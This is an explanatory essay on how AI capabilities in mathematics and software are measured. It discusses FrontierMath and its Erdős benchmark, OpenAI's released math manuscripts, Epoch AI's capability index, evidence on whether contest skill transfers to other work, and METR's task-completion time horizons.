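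Those numbers give a rough bound on the effect of the errors. If correct solvers had lost the mark on all 19 flawed problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 percent on the old Tier 4, and a score of 48 percent could have meant success on as many as 77 percent of the sound problems. The true effect was probably smaller, since some of the errors may not have changed the marking. Still, Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, noted that the correction raised scores for all the models without much changing their order. It reported a score of roughly 88 percent for Claude Fable 5 on Tier 4 in mid-June. Part of the rise from 48 to 88 percent within weeks therefore came from repairs to the test.

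Another doubt is that OpenAI could in principle have trained its models on some of the test problems. When GPT-5 Pro was tested, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If the same arrangement still applied in September, such training could not explain much of Astra's score. Astra missed only about one problem in total, so it must have solved nearly all of those held back from OpenAI.

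At 97.6 percent, Tier 4 was saturated, and its scores had become a lower bound on ability. Solvers of very different strength would get almost the same result, as with the hardest Codeforces problems. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 800 points above all 43 problems would fail 0.4 of them on average, and one rated 1,200 points above them would fail 0.04, so both would usually solve every problem. Harder problems would be needed to tell them apart.

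### Testing AI on problems nobody has solved

Open problems have no published solution for a model to recall, and their difficulty has no upper limit. But early claims that models had solved them were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues those problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

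Later results were real. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows barely faster than n. The model constructed arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ > 0.

A series of such announcements is still not a measurement. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and the extent of human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to fix this with a benchmark. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the problems still open in August 2026, favouring those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper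 in a high-level journal.

Marking was the main difficulty, and other projects had tried two ways of dealing with it. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, uses problems whose solutions are concrete objects that a program can test. Most open problems require a general proof instead, and Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the benchmark's tasks are impossible. First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, used human referees. In its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The organisers would have to repeat this review for every new model.

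The Erdős benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The grading is therefore almost certain to be correct, but the task is harder because a system must also prove any standard result that Lean's library lacks. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A low score may reflect trouble with Lean as well as with the mathematics.

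Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. All attempts together cost more than $220,000.

One of the three extra solutions settled the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two always work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but the set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works and has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any ε above zero, however small, there are sets with N ≤ ε·2ⁿ. The model did this during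 the main run, but the solution cost $405, so it did not count toward the score.

The repeated attempts suggest that the 3 percent score is better understood as the share of listed problems Astra can solve at that price than as its chance of solving any given problem. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. If every problem had the same 3 percent chance of being solved at each attempt, six successes out of six would be practically impossible. A somewhat stronger model might solve many more problems, or no more than Astra did.

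The number of solved problems rose quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The results filled 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI began testing its models more widely on open problems after the models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. The model received about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

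Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 percent, but this is a rough guide because OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish, and a family may not correspond to one problem. The company also withheld the prompts and the problems that the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to publish those failures. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that he also advised treating any claim that a single agent solved these problems in one go as unverified until others can run the model. Bloom's list partly checks for selective reporting, because he chose its problems in August, before OpenAI chose which results to publish.

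OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised another 14, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. Experts had not read through the collection, and some found the papers close to unreadable, so the small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the remaining papers are correct.

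At the end of November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results had no Lean proof. Sutherland expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. This seems reasonable, but it is one mathematician's forecast and can't replace checking the proofs.

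Even when a proof is written in Lean, someone must check that the code proves what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution, with Lean code, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code and the paper did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean also does not check whether a result is new. Scientific American reported that the key step in one Astra result, which had looked like a breakthrough, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

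### Who would pay for the answers

Nobody pays for the answer to an AIME question or an olympiad problem, because the organisers had it before the contest began. A high score has economic value only as evidence that the same system can do something else, and how well mathematics scores correlate with other benchmarks is a separate empirical question. FrontierMath is somewhat closer to paid work, because its problems require long calculations with a definite result, which engineers and financial analysts pay for. But like a company that needs a program, these buyers have no answer key, and a FrontierMath score leaves out the cost of checking the result.

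A solution to an open problem is at least new. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of one at about $10,000, the $300 budget divided by the 3 percent success rate, and suggest that this may be modest for an important problem. That figure reflects prices in August and September 2026, when the price of a given level of performance was falling, and no customer had offered to pay it. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, which is more than the prize is worth. It did so after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of the Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, which describes such results as an unusual form of marketing. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University gives a different explanation in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026): companies believe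 that general intelligence will require the precision of mathematics. Both explanations imply that the companies expect to make money from something other than the theorems.

The theorems may eventually be worth a great deal. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. History offers some support for this, although the wait can be long. When Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, no economist could have estimated its value. It had no large commercial use until after 1977, in the RSA method of encryption.

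Two claims that OpenAI made in late October 2026 show how much the practical stakes vary. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof is correct, software for biology or databases might one day run faster, though an algorithm that is faster in theory can be useless in practice. The other was a proof, which OpenAI has not released, that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Many physicists would have little use for the proof because the theory already predicts their measurements.

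This would barely show up in national accounts, since OpenAI put the manuscripts online for free. The scores also don't show that a system could take over a mathematician's job. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether AI can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own research, discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

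## Whether contest skill carries over to other work

Nobody pays for the answers to contest problems, so a contest score matters mainly for what it implies about other work. Psychologists use the term "transfer" when a skill learned in one setting helps in another. OpenAI wrote in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that it started with contests because the problems demand hard thinking and a computer can grade them objectively. Thousands of people have also attempted the same problems, so a model's score can be compared with human scores, which few tests of office work allow.

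The qualities that make a contest a good test don't make the skill it measures useful elsewhere. The main evidence that contest skill carries over is that models that do well on one kind of benchmark usually do well on others. This pattern is regular enough for Epoch AI to condense dozens of benchmarks into one number.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No model has taken every benchmark, and a plain average would penalise a model for having taken the harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this with the statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which resembles the way examiners compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

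score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. The formula is related to the Elo equation, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50 percent, one at 160 would score 88 percent, and one at 170 would score 98 percent. The second ten-point gain in capability raises the score by much less than the first, so the index needs harder benchmarks to separate the strongest models.

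According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Every score must lie between 0 and 1. The list has no Codeforces ratings, but it includes many mathematics benchmarks, from a mock AIME to FrontierMath. Epoch AI adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and known errors in the tests, uses each model's best result across its settings, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

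The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-4 scores about 126. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with 166. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A 14-point gain is 70 percent of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

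Small score differences between models mean little. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, but its 90 percent confidence interval, 159.3 to 165.8, includes the previous leader's score of 161.7.

### Why the scores rise together

A single number can summarise many benchmarks only if they rank models in mostly the same order. In January 2026, Epoch AI compared model rankings for every pair among 15 benchmarks, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs within one category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. On these figures, a coding test predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

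The correlation between any single pair of benchmarks is weak evidence. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those have a correlation of 0.7 or more with a given ranking, so two unrelated benchmarks would reach that level by chance about 12 percent of the time. A median over 105 pairs is much steadier than a single correlation.

A more serious problem is that the models come from different years. One of the data sets runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would beat the older one on almost any test. Epoch AI cautions that such long spans raise the correlations. If a developer improved its models' mathematics and Spanish every year through separate projects, ranking the models by either skill would give the same order. The rank correlation would be 1 even though neither skill had helped the other.

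Burnham, writing for Epoch AI in August 2026, considered two possible explanations for the correlation between AI performance in different domains. Companies may simply be working on every domain at once, for example by buying training data for each, in which case the correlation has no deeper explanation. Or models may have a general ability, something like IQ in humans, which he suggested might have to do with how long a text a model can produce while still reasoning coherently.

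A jump in a contest rating is evidence of improvement at untested jobs if a general ability underlies both. If companies instead improve each domain separately, the jump shows only that the developer worked on contests, and a firm that wants to know whether a model can do bookkeeping has to test that directly.

Comparing models of about the same age removes most of the effect of time. Epoch AI also calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Anthropic's models score above their general level in software and below it in mathematics, though the mathematics gap may be narrowing. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. It set a record of 170 in mathematics in September 2026 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

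The two models finish in a different order in each field, which wouldn't happen if a single ability determined every score, so developers' choices evidently matter. But Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software is only about five months of progress at 14 points a year, and it is small next to the roughly 30 points the leading score has gained since September 2024. Some of that common rise could come from shared ability and some from spending on every domain at once, and these figures can't separate the two.

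### Tests that developers could not prepare for

If progress depends on buying data for each domain, models should improve much less at tasks for which nobody could buy data. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) tries to create such a task, using 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. The model reads each position as text and submits a move. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret and does not publish the prompts or positions.

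Burnham reported that AI systems had improved at the puzzles, although it seemed unlikely that developers had trained them on this game. This is good evidence that new skill extends beyond the exact tasks in training. It is harder to judge how far it extends. A model might benefit from practice at the ordinary version of the game, and outsiders cannot check how similar the two versions are because the test is kept secret to protect it.

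MirrorCode, the program-rewriting test, varies the programming language instead. Systems usually write each program once in Go, a popular language, and once in Ada, for which far less public code exists. Burnham says systems do nearly as well in the rarer languages, so they can't simply be reproducing familiar Go code. But the task is otherwise the same, with an exact specification and automatic tests. The systems have probably also seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports successes on several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failures on some that did. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed.

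*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five programming languages that hardly anyone writes, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. Public projects in these languages are 1,000 to 100,000 times rarer than projects in Python, and no company has a commercial reason to train on them. Sharma and Chopra argue that near-perfect scores in ordinary languages increasingly come from memorisation.

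According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, the strongest coding agents get around the difficulty by writing a program in a familiar language that generates the code in the unfamiliar one. Their performance dropped sharply when the rules forbade this. Written advice about the method hardly helped weaker agents. Python helper code derived from Claude Opus's work greatly improved two of them, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, but a third, Haiku 4.5, still did badly.

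Whether this counts as transfer depends on why one asks. A psychologist might conclude that the agents still think in Python, but an employer who needed a working program would have one and wouldn't much care how the agent produced it.

Models have been weaker at learning from experience. Epoch AI tests this by having them play part of Earthborne Rangers, a long strategic board game, several times. In its early experiments, their scores stayed roughly flat with practice and well below an expert's. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has seen frontier models play better than the median human on average. This shows that newer models are better at an obscure game, but not that they have started to improve by playing it.

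### OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI's early reasoning models offer a historical test because the company measured them on both contests and more ordinary programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects, which a model has to fix by changing the code. People checked the problems for fairness. HackerRank Astra has 65 small projects, many with several files, in web frameworks such as React and Django. The table shows the gains at each step. The middle columns are in percentage points, and the last uses Epoch AI's later estimates of the ECI.

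| Step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | HackerRank Astra | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +8.1 | +10.0 | +7.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +8.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | +22.8 | No result | +4.4 |

OpenAI concluded that better reasoning extends beyond contests to real software work. The SWE-bench scores in the table seem to support this, since they rose by about two percentage points for every 100 points of contest rating at each step. But contest training need not have caused this steady pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1 and does not say how much of the training used contest problems and how much used software tasks. If it used more of both, both scores would have risen without any transfer between the two skills.

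OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it tested that model on SWE-bench with an outside harness called Agentless. Some of the later gains may have come from models learning to use tools, which would be useful to customers but is different from reasoning.

The results on HackerRank Astra seem less encouraging. From o1-preview to o1, the contest rating rose enough that o1 would finish ahead of o1-preview about 92 percent of the time, but the Astra score rose by only three points, or about two of the 65 projects. This result is compatible with almost no transfer, but also with a moderate amount that the test was too small to detect.

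The step from o1 to o3 brought the largest increase in contest rating but the smallest increase in the ECI, which suggests that the rating overstated the improvement. Part of the reason may be that o3 made 1,162 attempts at each contest problem. The ECI also covers science questions, games and writing, where o3 may have improved less than it did in programming.

The extra programming training that turned o1 into o1-ioi raised its contest rating by 134 points. Running both models on SWE-bench would have been a cleaner test of whether that training also helped with ordinary software, but OpenAI's paper doesn't report this comparison.

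### Practising for the test

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview published by Patel, Sutskever explained his doubts about transfer by comparing two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel said the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and create variations to get more.

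The two students might have the same rating, but the second is more promising because they needed little practice to reach it, which the rating doesn't show. The comparison with models is less convincing when it comes to the time practice takes away from other learning. A person who spends 10,000 hours on contests can't spend those hours learning other things, but a model can practise contests and then billing software, as long as someone pays for the computing and builds the exercises.

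Sutskever is also concerned about which exercises get built. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, developers hardly need to choose their data because they use nearly all the text they can get. In reinforcement learning they have to choose, since each training environment is a task with its own grader. Sutskever has heard that every company has a team producing these environments. He suspects that the teams take inspiration from the benchmarks, because everyone wants good scores on release day.

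This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It can happen without cheating. Contest scores indicated general programming skill partly because few people had anything to gain from raising the score alone. Once a high score helps to sell a model, developers have a reason to raise the score directly. Burnham calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where a model scores well but lags at the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. He suggests that developers of open-weight models, who have fewer resources, may concentrate on a few central domains such as coding and neglect many others with economic value.

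Sceptics also point to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its Elo rating rose far above those of the best human players between 2015 and 2017, but few people took this as a sign that it could soon do office work. Its successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained it separately for each game. The example shows that a program's rating can rise greatly without the program having any general ability.

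AlphaGo could only play Go, so there were no other scores to compare. A language model that solves contest problems can also draft a contract or fix a web page, and researchers can measure whether it gets better at those tasks too. The AlphaGo example doesn't prove that the same thing has happened with language models, but it is a good reason to demand such measurements before drawing conclusions from a contest rating.

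In 2025, Epoch AI offered a more innocent explanation for the mismatch. Researchers who worked on language models around 2016 did not expect them to do economically useful work, so they built benchmarks that were simple and cheap to run. AI then improved faster than they had expected, and people began to read economic meaning into tests that nobody had designed to measure it. Some of these tests are still in the ECI, such as LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The explanation fits them better than it fits FrontierMath, which was written to challenge models that were already capable. The ECI now also includes GDPval and other attempts to test paid work.

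### Amodei's case for broader training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks weak transfer is temporary. In a February 2026 interview, which Patel published as *We are near the end of the exponential*, he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-1, its 2018 language model, on a small and narrow collection of text, mostly fiction. Getting better at that text did not help much with other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it. Amodei recalled giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern with a rough form of linear regression.

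He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved to code and are now adding many other tasks. He says they want all these environments for breadth, just as they once collected web pages without caring about any particular page.

Patel doubted that models generalise well. Companies are paying for environments that teach models to use particular products, such as the messaging program Slack, and he asked why anyone would need to build these environments if models generalised well. Amodei answered that the aim was never to cover every skill. He said that Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to others, but he gave no figures and admitted some uncertainty about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

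The analogy with GPT-2 is plausible, but Sutskever's remarks show a weakness in it. The web offered an enormous range of text at almost no cost, and predicting the next word required no separate grader. For reinforcement learning, by contrast, somebody has to build each environment and decide what counts as success. Broad training is therefore more expensive, and it is likely to come first where grading is easy. Burnham thinks it entirely possible that models have already crossed a threshold and are getting better at everything at once, but considers the question open.

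### What happens when researchers train on one subject

Experiments can test this more directly than rankings can, by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance on others before and after. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model that had only been pre-trained. They trained it on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They trained other copies on the same number of prompts from different sources, including ordinary conversation. For the conversation prompts, a second model trained on human preferences scored the replies.

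| Percentage score on | Before training | After competition mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA, expert science questions | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, open-ended requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training raised the coding score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming, so contest skill did transfer to coding. Yin and colleagues also found that most of the improvement on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning errors, so the model had not merely learned to format its answers.

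As the conversation column shows, training on chat, with no reference answers, helped mathematics and coding about as much as training on contest problems did. Contest problems kept an advantage on AIME (14.3 percent, compared with 11.7 for chat) and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems (61.1 percent, compared with 56.4). One possible explanation is that pre-training had already given the model much of this ability and almost any sensible reinforcement learning would bring it out. Yin and colleagues' finding that about 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains in mathematics and coding fits that idea. If so, the large early gains are weak evidence of what further contest training would do for a model that has already had plenty of it.

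The gains from training on mathematics carried over poorly to open-ended requests. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often another language model prefers the system's reply to a reference reply. Training on mathematics raised this score, but to less than half the score from training on conversation. Broadening the training to checkable questions from science, business and history hardly closed the gap. The score reached 35.1, and another model trained on 46 times as many such questions scored 30.3.

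This result counts against the simplest version of Amodei's argument, since adding subjects was not enough while the reward still depended only on the final answer. He does include more subjective rewards among the tools for reinforcement learning, and those worked here. The models were also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may generalise better.

In other experiments, mathematics training also transferred to other subjects, but the size of the effect varied. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that it preserved or slightly improved small models' scores in coding and general reasoning, far from the 24-point jump in Yin and colleagues' results. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured a statistical guarantee on accuracy rather than accuracy itself. Training on mathematics helped every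 other subject and was the best source of transfer, while training on the other subjects did little for mathematics and sometimes made it worse. For SQL, the database query language and the subject in that experiment closest to ordinary office work, the guaranteed accuracy stayed below 13 percent whichever other subject the model had trained on.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports, by contrast, that training on any of four subjects improved performance in mathematics, while performance in logic and puzzles depended mostly on training in those subjects. It also reports that mathematics training raised the score on GPQA from 10.7 to 19.6 percent. GPQA normally offers four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. If the experiment kept that format, both scores were below chance, and much of the gain may have come from learning to format answers correctly. Yin and colleagues'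 model, which started well above chance, gained nothing on GPQA from the same kind of training.

The training method also affects whether skill carries over. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were strong at mathematics and found that only some had carried their gains over to other subjects. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) links the difference to how developers teach the mathematics. Models that learn by imitating worked solutions tend to lose other skills. Reinforcement learning preserves those skills better but does little to improve them.

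The obvious alternative is to train on realistic work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change an existing software project without breaking it. The reward was the share of requested checks that the new code passed (0.25 for three of 12, for example), but it fell to zero if the change broke anything that had worked before. This rule penalises the kind of mistake Sutskever described, in which a model fixes one bug and creates another.

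The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. It rose from 60.1 to 64.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder software problems, and from 31.0 to 43.4 percent on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects might take an expert up to 400 hours, it completed five of 20, up from one, using a harness it had never trained with. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE typically passed 86 percent of the required tests. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned through training to complete the tasks.

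Mehta and both colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data, and they ran each benchmark only once. All six benchmarks involve coding, so the results extend only to new and longer software projects. They did not repeat the experiment with 1,700 competition problems in place of the realistic tasks, which would be the most useful follow-up for judging whether contest skill carries over.

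## Task-completion measures

Task-completion measures test more directly whether AI can do useful work, by giving it tasks and checking whether it completes them. The best known is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

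A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, though people often take it for the length of time the model can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and when it succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person.

### From human times to a curve

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can score. The original set had 170 tasks that took people between two seconds and eight hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons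 of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person took one hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

The model then attempts every task several times inside a harness. METR ran each task about eight times in the original study, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and now runs each six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length, so that every doubling counts as an equal step. The curve can be written as

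p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b says how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with task length in place of the opponent's rating.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the curve. The odds of failure on a task of length t are (t/h)^b, where h is the 50 percent horizon. At 80 percent success those odds are one quarter, so b is ln 4 divided by ln(289/27), or about 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by 1.5. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43 percent chance of completing an eight-hour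 one.

### What an employer can do with 50 percent

An engineer who would need time T for a task can instead let an AI attempt it and spend time r checking the result. If the AI succeeds with probability p, and the engineer always detects a failure and then starts from scratch, the expected time is r + (1 − p)T. This saves time only when r is less than pT. Opus 4.5 therefore saves time on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes if checking takes less than about 2 hours 25 minutes, and on a 27-minute task if checking takes less than 22 minutes.

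A system may therefore save more time on long tasks, where its success rate is 50 percent, than on short ones, where it is 80 percent. If checking the output takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the expected saving is 87 minutes on the long task and 16 on the short one. But this calculation assumes that the engineer notices every failure. An error in the billing system described earlier may stay hidden until the end of the month, so an employer might reasonably demand a success rate far above 80 percent for that work.

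Marcus makes this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a chart based on 50 percent success does not address reliability at all. His objection holds for the length of the horizons, which are much shorter at higher reliability. Extending Opus 4.5's curve would give a 90 percent horizon of about seven minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not publish a 99 percent figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates.

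The extrapolation to seven seconds should not be taken literally, because real success rates do not follow such a smooth curve. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon lies near the end of that range, where a slight change in a model's success rate could move the estimate by many minutes.

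Failures are concentrated in certain tasks, even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks the model always completes can get much better reliability than the average suggests by giving it only those. Running the model again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

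### The trend in time horizons

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded values:

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. The higher figure comes from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026. That version added long tasks and removed some flawed ones, so values from the two versions should not go on one chart.

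The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that recent models improved about tenfold a year on the newer suite, or doubled about every three and a half months. The table also shows this acceleration, with horizons rising tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

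Fithian concludes that raising the time horizon from three to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within the easier range, yet it took longer than the rise after o1. If he is right, time horizons understate how much progress sped up after o1.

The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain, though. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives Opus 4.5 a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and it is hard to locate a model's limit without failures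 as well as successes. Even the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval, 5.3 hours, would mean a doubling about every five months since o1, still faster than before.

Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered the figure to about 12 hours in March 2026 after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

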